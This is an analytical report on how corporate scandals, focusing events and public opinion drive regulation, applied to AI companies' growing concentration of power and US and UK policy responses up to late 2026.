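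The check may not vanish altogether. As Snowden showed, one person can now copy far more documents than a clerk with a filing cabinet could, and automated systems keep detailed logs. Developers can also train AI to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript would. But thousands of soldiers each make a partly separate decision, so a commander can't be sure how many will obey. Copies of one model are likely to respond alike, and whoever controls the model's training may be able to change how all of them respond.

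South Korea is trying to make refusal depend less on individual courage. Hwang (2026) reports in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* that in June 2026 the defence ministry was reviewing rules that would let troops question orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them. Someone would have to build that option into a military AI system before the order came, and the government buying the system might prefer one without it.

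## Can a corporate scandal do the work of a crisis?

Insiders such as Edward Snowden and Péter Magyar gave the public something specific to be angry about. Without that, people can dislike concentrated power for decades and do little about it, as Americans did while antitrust enforcement declined. They had noticed the problem, but it wasn't a priority. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee think a corporate scandal can make it a priority, even without a disaster or a crash.

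### Why disapproval seldom becomes pressure

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake tends to out-organise a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a new rule would cost three AI suppliers $100 million each and save 100 million taxpayers $5 each. The taxpayers would gain more in total than the suppliers would lose. But each supplier has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while few taxpayers would give up an evening for $5. Taxpayers who stay at home also get the $5 if the rule passes, so each taxpayer has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can offer their members something that outsiders don't get.

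Business therefore has an advantage on subjects that few voters follow. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that organised managers generally got the rules they wanted. They relied more on skilled lobbying and legislators' deference than on campaign donations. Culpepper calls this "quiet politics". When many voters take a lasting interest in an issue, as they have in executive pay, politics becomes noisy and business can lose. Similarly, American Affairs reports that Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless it had public opinion on its side.

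Public attention doesn't always hurt business, however. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Swiss business groups lost a popular vote on executive pay but helped to defeat an inheritance tax in another vote by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms.

Some technology companies have a further source of protection, which *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen 2019) calls platform power. Many people depend on Amazon or Google and also like using them, whereas consumers depended on U.S. Steel without liking it. Politicians hesitate to interfere with services that voters use every day, and the companies can ask their users for help. When American cities proposed rules that Uber opposed, it often added a tab to its app that let customers send an objection to the city government.

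Culpepper and Thelen also cite a 2018 poll in which 56 per cent of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while 39 per cent wanted the government to do it. The poll is weak evidence of loyalty to the companies, since people may have other reasons for not wanting a government to decide what is false.

The alliance between a platform and its users can break if their interests visibly conflict, or if people start to think about an issue as citizens instead of consumers. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions argued that Uber's low prices depended on drivers who evaded tax. The largest union paid for comic videos about the harm to the welfare state, which got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber lost the argument to a well-organised opponent with money to spend, without a disaster or major exposé.

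### How a scandal could help

*Latent opinion* is a view that many people hold but do not act on until something draws their attention to the issue. The political scientist V. O. Key thought that latent opinion worried governments more than any other kind, because they can't tell when people will act on it. Culpepper and Lee argue in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026) that scandals can turn latent opinion into a demand for rules.

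In a scandal, somebody breaks a law or a norm, the public finds out, and the media cover it heavily and with disapproval. Voters get new information as a simple moral story. Lee told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that scandals also create common knowledge, because people can see that others have heard the same news. That eases Olson's problem. Someone who knows that millions of others are angry has less reason to think acting is pointless, and an angry person may not stop to ask whether $5 is worth an evening. But the anger won't change policy without a policy entrepreneur who has a proposal.

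Many scandals don't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the company often knows what it has done long before the public does and its victims may live anywhere. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler 2026) therefore drops two of his criteria, that the harm be concentrated and that officials and the public learn of the event at the same time. It points out that the 2008 financial crisis would fail both, since it hurt people everywhere and Goldman Sachs knew the market was falling well before most people. In the paper's account, what matters is that an event focuses public attention and that elites have trouble controlling how the media present it.

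The wider definition suits slow build-ups of power, because misconduct can go on for years and still become public in a day. But like the concept of a creeping crisis, it includes part of the result. Misconduct counts as a scandal only if it gets heavy coverage, so an exposé that everyone ignored would be excluded from the sample.

### Enron, Goldman Sachs and Cambridge Analytica

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, both after accounting frauds. Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on how companies report their finances and govern themselves. The Republican majority in the House had opposed it only weeks earlier. The finance professors Smith and Walter think the measures taken after Enron did more to relieve public anger than to prevent fraud.

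The second case began with a crisis. By April 2010, more than 18 months after the worst of the financial crash, Senate Republicans were filibustering a financial regulation bill. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) recounts how Senator Carl Levin then questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about emails in which employees had disparaged investments the bank was selling to its own clients. Culpepper and Lee, in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, found that the hearings made Goldman and its chief executive the face of finance. The filibuster collapsed within days, and the Dodd-Frank Act became law that July. According to Culpepper and Lee, nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, but opposing it had become politically damaging.

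The crash alone had evidently not been enough to pass this bill. But the scandal did not replace the crisis, because the crisis was the reason the bill existed. Before Levin's hearing, the bill was also already fairly close to the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, since Democrats and their allies held 59 Senate seats.

Cambridge Analytica is a better example of a scandal without a crisis. In 2018 journalists reported that this political consultancy had obtained private information on as many as 87 million people through a Facebook app, and could use it to aim messages at individual voters. In California a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, was already campaigning to put a privacy law on the ballot. Legislators expected his measure to win, so they passed their own version, which they could amend later.

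Companies immediately tried to weaken the new law. Mactaggart responded with a second ballot measure, which legislators could strengthen but not weaken. About 56 per cent of voters approved it in 2020. The companies then turned to other states. Culpepper told Grossmann that Amazon wrote Virginia's much weaker privacy law and that a legislator copied and introduced it.

### Two experiments on scandal and opinion

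These cases can't show whether the scandals changed what voters wanted, because many other things happened at the same time. *Banklash*, by Culpepper, Jung and Lee, tested this experimentally in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the US. In early 2020 the researchers surveyed 27,673 people, of whom 17,474 took part in a second round. In that round, most participants read one of five versions of a real scandal at a large bank in their country, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers. A control group read about a non-bank company's ordinary business. Participants then gave their views on financial regulation, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale.

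Across the six countries, each account of the scandal raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, a small change equal to 13 to 17 per cent of a standard deviation. An article about an individual victim raised support no more than a plain account of what the bank had done, although Lee had strongly expected it to.

The scandal articles, taken together, had a clear effect in Australia, France, Germany and the US, but not in Switzerland or the UK. A follow-up later in 2020 used other scandals and emphasised the banks' close ties to politicians. Its effect was clear in Australia, France and the UK, but not in Germany, the US or Switzerland, and averaged only 0.06 points, half the earlier average for the same kind of article. Many of these differences could be due to chance. For Switzerland, Culpepper and colleagues suggest that people trusted their banks more, so there was less hidden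 anger for a scandal to activate. This explanation fits the theory, but they had not predicted it.

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler ran the technology experiment in France, Germany, the UK and the US in March 2023. Participants answered questions about their views. About ten days later, 3,986 of them read either an article about Cambridge Analytica, based on real press coverage, or a neutral story about a business such as the retailer Office Depot.

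Reading about the scandal raised support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the US and 0.10 in the UK. The effects in France and Germany were also clear. People on the left and right reacted similarly. Among those who read the scandal article, strong support rose between the first and second surveys from 36 to 50 per cent for centrists and conservatives, and from 53 to 63 per cent for progressives. These percentages compare the same people before and after without subtracting any change in the control group, so they are weaker evidence than the effects on the five-point scale.

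The issue's personal importance to people rose by 0.44 points overall and by 0.55 in the US and France, more than their support for regulation did. This may be the study's most useful result for the question of concentrated power, because the public has often agreed with critics of big companies without paying attention to the issue.

Readers of the scandal article also became more willing to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The increase was clear in the combined sample and in Germany and the US, but in France and the UK it was too small to rule out chance. Those who came to see the issue as more important had started out unusually unlikely to act and had less trust in government. Culpepper and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that scandals can engage people who had stopped paying attention to politics. Part of this pattern may be statistical,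 since people who happen to give low answers in one survey tend to give higher ones in the next.

Anger rose sharply, and the team estimates that it accounts for nearly all of the article's effects. This is hard to establish because the researchers could randomly assign which article people read, but not whether they became angry. A worrying fact might make people angry and independently persuade them that regulation is necessary. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, so some readers may have reacted to that more than to the original misuse of data.

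### Does the anger last long enough to become law?

The technology experiment measured opinions soon after people had read a single article, and had no later survey to check whether the change lasted. Culpepper and Thelen warn that consumers "can get angry, but they also have short memories". Some other evidence suggests that a scandal's effects can last longer. In a poll taken about seven months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, only 22 per cent of Americans expressed at least a fair amount of trust in how Facebook handled their data. Two years after the poll, California's voters were still willing to tighten the privacy rules.

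Anger that fades quickly may be enough to pass a law if a bill is ready, as Dodd-Frank was, but keeping the law strong is harder. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, from some of Dodd-Frank's requirements. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Culpepper told Kempf (2026), in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, that laws passed after a scandal will almost inevitably go too far in places, and that governments then scale them back. He accepts this as a drawback of correcting a system that business usually dominates.

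The broadest evidence on whether scandals lead to regulation comes from accounting research. *Corporate Scandals & Regulation*, by Hail, Tahoun and Wang, covers 26 countries over more than 200 years and, according to a summary of the study (*Corporate scandals and regulation*), more than 2,000 episodes of scandal. Scandals tended to come before new regulation, which supports Culpepper and Lee. But in *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?*, Hail says that regulation also tended to come before further scandals, and he doubts that the rules served the public well. The further scandals may instead have arisen because new rules create new offences for people to expose.

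Some scandals change very little. In 2015 reporters revealed that Exxon's own scientists had modelled global warming accurately in the late 1970s, but that the company went on to stress the uncertainty in public. The revelation had no visible effect on American climate policy. Culpepper and Lee explain that most Americans had already made up their minds about climate change, so a scandal could not change their views as it could on a subject like bank regulation.

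Few people had settled views on cryptocurrency when the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, yet that scandal also failed to unite the public. In a survey soon afterwards, 31 per cent of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14 per cent of Republicans. FTX's founder was a prominent Democratic donor, and right-leaning media portrayed the collapse as one man's moral failure. Prospect suggests that scandals may be losing their power altogether as news audiences split up, and notes that the book's most compelling examples are at least ten years old.

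Lee concedes that the average effect of all corporate scandals might be small. He and Culpepper reasonably chose to study how reform becomes possible, so their cases can't show how often a scandal leads to a law.

### Would the new rules touch power itself?

The laws that followed these scandals mostly dealt with the kind of wrongdoing each had exposed. The Enron scandal led to rules on company accounts, the Goldman Sachs scandal helped to pass rules on banks, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal led to rules on privacy. The Enron and WorldCom scandals broke during the long decline in antitrust enforcement and did not reverse it. A privacy law could even help the largest companies if smaller competitors find it harder to pay for compliance.

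Europe is a partial exception. Culpepper credits the Cambridge Analytica scandal with helping the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, to win two laws on large technology companies, one of them on competition. But the EU had fined Google heavily over competition in 2017, before the scandal, so it is hard to say how much difference the scandal made.

The technology experiment can't settle the matter because none of the four statements in its scale mentioned monopoly or competition. They covered regulation in general, profits from private information, harmful content and the trade-off with innovation.

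Ida Tarbell's series on Standard Oil was better suited to a case for breaking up the company, because the secret rebates she described had helped it to gain its power. An AI scandal would likewise bear on concentration if the wrongdoing were itself a way of gaining power or using it. These are some imagined scandals at a company whose AI system decides cases for a benefits agency:

| What comes out | What people would probably demand | Effect on the company's power |
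|---|---|---|
| it leaked claimants' medical records | stricter data security | little, and small competitors might drop out |
| its system wrongly rejected thousands of claims | testing and a right of appeal | some, because appeals restore a check |
| it threatened to switch the system off unless the agency renewed its contract | a second supplier and a way to switch | a large reduction, if the agency can really leave |
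| it secretly changed its public chatbot's answers about a bill to regulate it | outside inspection, perhaps a break-up | potentially large |

The AI scandals that Culpepper considers likely mostly resemble the first two. He mentions a failure of AI in defence, an attack on hospitals and a financial crisis caused by overinvestment in data centres. He expects such an event to bring extensive AI regulation, and he may be right, but the most obvious demands would concern weapons, hospital security or bank lending. A crash could also reduce the number of AI companies.

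A gradual build-up of power may never produce a scandal that prompts a political response, because a scandal requires somebody to break a law or a norm. If every step is as ordinary as renewing a contract, there is nothing shocking for a leaker to reveal.

The government may also share the blame for a scandal. When the Snowden story broke in June 2013, the European Parliament was considering a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which lobbyists had nearly stopped with the help of more than 3,000 amendments. After the leaks, Parliament passed a strong version with only ten votes against. The US government, which had run the surveillance itself, took much longer to produce a privacy bill and consulted the technology companies closely, and its weak proposal died. A government that can't function without three AI suppliers would be in much the same position as the US government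 if a scandal revealed how it had come to depend on them.

Culpepper and Lee themselves don't recommend relying on scandals. Lee told Grossmann that democratic renewal can't come entirely from "stitching together a bunch of corporate scandals", and a scandal can take a long time to come. He told Simon (*In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy*) that about 200 food safety bills had failed in Congress before Upton Sinclair exposed the meat industry in the early twentieth century. Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to be a more durable check on platforms, because these bodies are less exposed to pressure from satisfied users. They can also examine lawful conduct that would never cause a scandal, as the British competition authority did when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff.

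## What has set off political responses to AI so far?

AI was a new issue in the American elections of November 2026, although no single accident or scandal dominated the campaign. That seems to count against the theory that political systems respond only after a shock, but governments had already been writing about AI for a decade. Technical advances and foreign competition prompted them at first, followed by a chatbot and later the price of electricity, and concentrated power was seldom their main concern.

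### Before ChatGPT

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had identified as central to its AI policy. He sorted the events they cited into two groups. The "traditional" group included technical advances, machines winning games, military and geopolitical developments, and warnings from experts. The "transformative" group consisted of protests, scandals and disasters.

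Forty of the documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Traditional events made up nearly 96 per cent of the 274 mentions. So officials cited events as reasons to act, but very few of those events had hurt anyone. They could have cited harmful events, including wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes.

Schiff defined events more loosely than Birkland, coded the documents alone and looked mainly at the executive branch, so the study can't show what influenced Congress. Still, 57 of the documents discussed ethics, which shows that officials could take an interest in it without a disaster. Their concrete proposals were mostly about research, skills and access to data.

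*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether public discussion of AI influenced discussion in Congress. It compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages tagged #AI with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, week by week from 2017 to 2019. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22 per cent. Congress's influence on public messages was much weaker.

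The increase was 20 per cent for messages about innovation and the economy, and 13 per cent for messages about ethics. Only the first was statistically significant. But a rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that Congress listened less on ethics than on the economy. Members of Congress also took up ethics largely on their own. The share of their AI messages that were about ethics grew from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the share of the public's reached only about 8 per cent.

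### A shock without a disaster

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 met three of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and most officials learned of it at the same time as the public. It had no identifiable group of victims, but it suggested future harm, because many people took a machine that could hold a conversation as a sign that much more powerful ones were coming.

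Governments reacted within a year. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. These were a G7 process, OECD reports, and an AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023.

Britain changed course especially quickly. In March 2023 its government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, without a new law. By November it had set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, links the shift to a perceived crisis, with people describing AI as a threat to humanity. That perception was enough to get AI onto the agenda, but it did not produce a general AI law in Britain. The European Union was already discussing a bill, and legislators added rules on general-purpose models to it. This fits Kingdon's view that a policy window helps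 most when a proposal is ready.

The focus on extinction also drew complaints. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) argues that regulators should ask who profits from the online spaces people share, and warns against sidestepping such "messier and more mundane" concerns. EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest* describes how the officials behind the 2023 initiatives presented the most advanced AI as a turning point for humankind. This framing could justify inspecting a few companies' models without asking whether so few companies should control them.

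The underlying technology had improved for years before most people noticed. OpenAI made the progress visible with a product launch, on a date it chose. A company that can decide when the public sees a change has some influence over whether the change looks sudden or gradual.

### Why data centres became the issue

Candidates of both parties campaigned in 2026 on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

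The clearest results were local. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) counts 41 ballot measures on data centres and reports that all but one went against the data centres. He also quotes an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races.

AI's effect on the national result is less clear. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The polls fit his view better. Saad's (2026) *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first in a Gallup survey. Huang's (2026)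 *国际观察丨美国中期选举*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues in a Pew survey of voters.

Huang also cites polls in which just over 40 per cent of voters opposed new data centres in the country, while more than 70 per cent opposed them near their own community. Ben Green of the University of Michigan told Xinhua that people can feel the effects of data centres directly. A data centre has an address and neighbours, and often a public hearing before construction, so each town experienced its arrival as a single event even though data centres spread gradually across the country. People can also compare this year's electricity bill with last year's, much as farmers compared railroad charges.

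These votes may do little about concentrated power. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. That would slow the industry, but companies that already have data centres would keep them, while a new competitor might be unable to build any. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises another objection, from the journalist Casey Newton, that AI companies can move their data centres to other states or countries.

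Some of the winners did talk about power. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects extracts from victory speeches. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said AI was too important to leave to President Trump and "a few of these tech bros making all the rules". Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois attacked "tech robber barons", a phrase that recalls the campaigns against Standard Oil. Peggy Flanagan, a Senate candidate in Minnesota, promised that an "AI bot" would not decide whether patients get the care their doctors prescribe. Claimants might have a similar complaint about the benefits agency's system.

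Others spoke about jobs, children or local data centres. Hendrix chose speeches because they mentioned technology, so the collection can't establish how common any of these themes was, though it does show that politicians expected an audience for complaints about power.

### What the polls asked

In a poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in the autumn of 2026, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a separate poll reported in September, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

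The AP-NORC poll also asked how important various goals should be for the government. The results that Ortutay and Sanders report cover six of them:

| Goal | Share calling it "extremely" or "very" important |
|---|---|
| keeping AI under human control | about 8 in 10 |
| protecting workers | about 8 in 10 |
| minimising environmental harm | most |
| growing the economy | most |
| promoting innovation | about half |
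| competing with China | slightly under half |

None of the six goals is about the power of AI companies. The first, that humans control AI, comes closest, but someone who wants that may be thinking of a machine that ignores instructions. As worded, the goal would be met even if three chief executives controlled every powerful system. A teacher who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders complained that the government would let companies "do whatever they want", but the figures don't measure how many people share that concern.

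The wording also reveals little about priorities, because people can call all six goals very important without choosing among them. The Pew ranking suggests that many voters who want firm rules for AI would still vote on something else. In V. O. Key's terms, this would be latent opinion.

Politicians had some room to compete on AI. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how President Trump handled it, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that clear majorities of voters in both parties considered the future of democracy very important to their vote. A candidate who presented AI companies' power as a threat to democracy might therefore reach people who don't care much about technology. This is speculation, since the survey did not link AI companies' power to democracy.

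### Three bills and a speech

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI models, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The FRONTIER Act began as a joint proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities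 grow.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His reason, according to his office's text of the speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, was that AI could reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He wants an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

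| Response | Apparent trigger | Main harm addressed | Limit on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute and summit, 2023 | ChatGPT | dangerous models | outside testing, with companies' cooperation |
| Data-centre votes, 2026 | local projects, electricity bills | costs to residents | slower growth, but perhaps less competition |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | no single event | dangerous models | government could block a model |
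| MONITOR Act | no single event | dangerous models | approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | no single event | dangerous models, harm to third parties | evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on capabilities |
| Burnham's call | fear of self-improving AI | loss of human control | independent checks, if countries agree |

The bills would limit AI companies' power by requiring them to get approval to release models. But approval would depend mainly on whether a model is dangerous. A company with a safe model could still take over the work of every large ministry, and the government could become unable to stop relying on it. The bills would also give federal officials considerable authority over which companies can sell their best products, and a government could misuse that authority to reward its friends.

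Nobody knows yet how much of this will pass. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reads the midterms as a vote for such rules and argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, though President Trump would have to sign it. Newton is more cautious. Newsroom America reports that he compares AI to social media, which Congress debated at length after the 2016 election but never meaningfully regulated, leaving most of the regulating to judges and juries.

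### A contract that became a public fight

One dispute in 2026 was about power from the start. Anthropic's contract to supply its Claude models to the US Defense Department ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures.

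The episode began as an ordinary negotiation over contract terms. It became news because Anthropic refused the new terms and the other side punished it in public. If Anthropic had quietly accepted, there might have been nothing to report. A gradual build-up of power can therefore produce a visible event when somebody resists, even without an accident.

People could easily disagree about who had too much power. One view was that a private company should not tell an elected government how to use its army. Another was that the government had threatened a company's business to get a limit on surveillance removed. The Israeli polls on the courts in 2023 suggest that such disputes can divide the public instead of producing a common demand.

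The dispute also gives mixed evidence on how much the military depends on Anthropic. A second supplier was ready the same day, so Anthropic could not dictate terms. Yet in the war with Iran, which began a day later, the military's Maven system was reportedly still running Claude, as The Next Web noted in June. The military could evidently contract with a new supplier faster than it could remove the old one's software.

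### Would an accident bring regulation?

People who worry about AI safety have debated for years whether a warning shot, such as an AI accident, would make governments act. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people rarely change course without a single moment that forces them to. In its example, the writer ignored the risks of a bad diet until a blood test showed high levels of fat, then changed habits almost at once. A routine measurement was enough to prompt that change, without a heart attack.

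In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore (2025), founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, calls the hope for a helpful disaster callous and mistaken. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. The deaths come to light one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next.

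One reader of the essay pointed out that political scientists already have a theory of focusing events, and another that punctuated equilibrium has reasonable support. A third suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead of disasters, and keeping proposals ready for them. Elmore accepted that change can come in bursts, but replied that nobody can use a burst without years of persuasion beforehand. Birkland found something similar about earthquakes and hurricanes, so the two sides disagree less than the word "myth" suggests.

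Elmore argues that ChatGPT was a good warning shot because it surprised people who believed that computers couldn't talk like that. One reply agreed that ChatGPT set off a burst of policymaking but added that little of it lasted.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) sets out stricter conditions. An event has to be likely, early enough to matter, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody needs a policy ready. The post then goes through several possible disasters and finds problems with all of them:

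- **A pandemic that somebody created with AI.** Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and proving that AI helped would be harder. Governments might also respond by using more AI in medicine.
- **A cyberattack on essential services.** The attack on the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages across the south-eastern United States. But after many smaller attacks, another may surprise nobody, and companies would probably offer AI as the defence.
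- **Armed robots.** Footage of one confronting a crowd would be shocking, but drones that drop tear gas have already appeared without any lasting response, and people may get used to each further step.

The post concludes that there may never be a warning shot that brings an adequate response, meaning restraints strong enough to prevent superintelligence from killing everyone. An accident could still lead to a new law, an agency and prosecutions, even if these fell far short of that standard. The argument is therefore too pessimistic as a forecast of whether governments will respond at all.

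Its condition about backlash is more useful here, because it separates an event that alarms people from one that makes them want restraint.

Others have focused on preparing for a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends giving AI safety institutes formal powers in advance, with set conditions for triggering them and democratic accountability for their use. It also recommends that officials and experts plan how to explain a crisis to the public. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI with spaceflight and aviation, where engineers could learn from fatal accidents because they understood their machines well enough to find the cause. It questions whether anyone understands AI that well. If no one does, even a government that wanted to act might not know what to require.

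The AI accidents discussed in this debate would probably, like most scandals, lead to rules about the harm they revealed without addressing concentrated power. Emergency powers to shut down models might save lives, but on Higgs's account of crises, those powers could also outlast the emergency.

### Two readings of the record

The response to AI can be read as refuting the theory, because AI became a political issue without a catastrophe. The spread of data centres, worries about work and a chatbot's release brought public attention, local bans and serious bills in Congress. If "event" means a disaster, this is good evidence against the first premise, that political systems react mainly to sudden, visible events. The evidence is weaker if product launches and local building projects also count as events. But a society that develops AI will always have plenty of those, so the premise rules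 out less as the definition widens.

On the other reading, people paid attention to harms they could see nearby and largely overlooked concentrated power. The bills and the limited polling evidence fit this reading. For example, the government's growing dependence on AI suppliers was not a main campaign issue, even though the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department had exposed it only months earlier.

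The second reading seems closer to the truth so far, but it separates nearby harms from power too sharply. Farmers who resented their freight bills were complaining about a nearby harm, and their complaints led to public control over railroad rates. Anger about electricity prices could similarly lead to rules on how much influence AI companies have over utilities and local governments. That will probably depend on whether someone has such a proposal ready. Most of the proposals members of Congress had ready in December 2026 were about safety.

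It is also too early to treat the absence of a law as a failure to respond. Congress took almost twenty years to regulate railroads, and ChatGPT is only four years old. But AI is developing faster than railroads did, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

### Does AI progress still count as gradual?

In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

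The faster progress that METR found can still come in small steps that go unnoticed, but it weakens the argument that gradual change leaves time to respond.

As a hypothetical example, if the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every six months, it would grow 16-fold during a two-year fight over a bill. If it doubled every three months, it would grow 256-fold, and legislators would be voting on rules for systems that hardly resembled those they had first discussed. In the earlier example with a threshold for action, this faster growth would make AI less like the slow cases that never cause alarm and more like the fast ones that cause it too late.

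But the earlier index measured power, while METR measured ability at one company on one kind of task. Ministries don't sign contracts faster at the same rate that models improve. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that the pace depends on how quickly organisations change, power could still build up slowly while the technology improves quickly. That would leave more time to respond than you would expect from the capability figures, at least until AI systems can do much of the reorganising too.

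The public also sees little of the change. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Few voters see such filings, though investors read them closely.

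## What can bring a slow build-up to attention before a crisis?

American law requires companies that offer shares to the public to disclose their main risks, whether or not anybody is worried about them. Governments could write similar rules about concentrated power, requiring officials to examine a build-up before something goes wrong. Such a rule may help people notice a build-up without making it a priority, though, and even a rule that did both would not necessarily overcome people who can block action.

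### Indicators that start from a fixed year

Published figures can help people notice a slow build-up, and they helped prompt both bird flu planning and the Celler-Kefauver Act. Each figure should be compared with the figure for a fixed year, because a moving baseline can hide slow growth.

Publishing a figure doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. According to Signé, Cairney and Zahariadis expect indicators to push a problem onto the agenda when they change suddenly, but a slow build-up may never produce a sudden change. Statisticians could partly address this by publishing a yes-or-no answer beside the percentage, because people notice slow change more easily in that form.

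Governments could publish several measures for AI, but each has a difficulty:

| Measure, compared with a fixed year | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| each company's share of AI computing capacity | who can build and run the largest models | owners rent capacity to others, and many details are secret |
| each supplier's share of public AI contracts | governments' reliance on a few firms | prices and resellers hide dependence |
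| each company's share of model use | whose systems influence the most decisions | companies count use differently, and nobody can fully count use of downloaded models |
| how long an agency could work without its supplier | dependence itself | only a realistic drill can measure it |

Spending is an especially poor measure of dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to American federal agencies for $1. Those deals would look negligible in a table of contract values, even if thousands of officials came to rely on the products. A list of direct suppliers could also miss Claude's role in the Maven system, because the military gets Maven from Palantir, not from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

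Financial regulators have a better model. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made banks keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how they would leave the important ones. In November 2025, regulators used these registers to name 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Ministries could keep the same kind of register. But a written exit plan can be unrealistic, so switching a supplier's system off for a day to see which services stop would be more useful.

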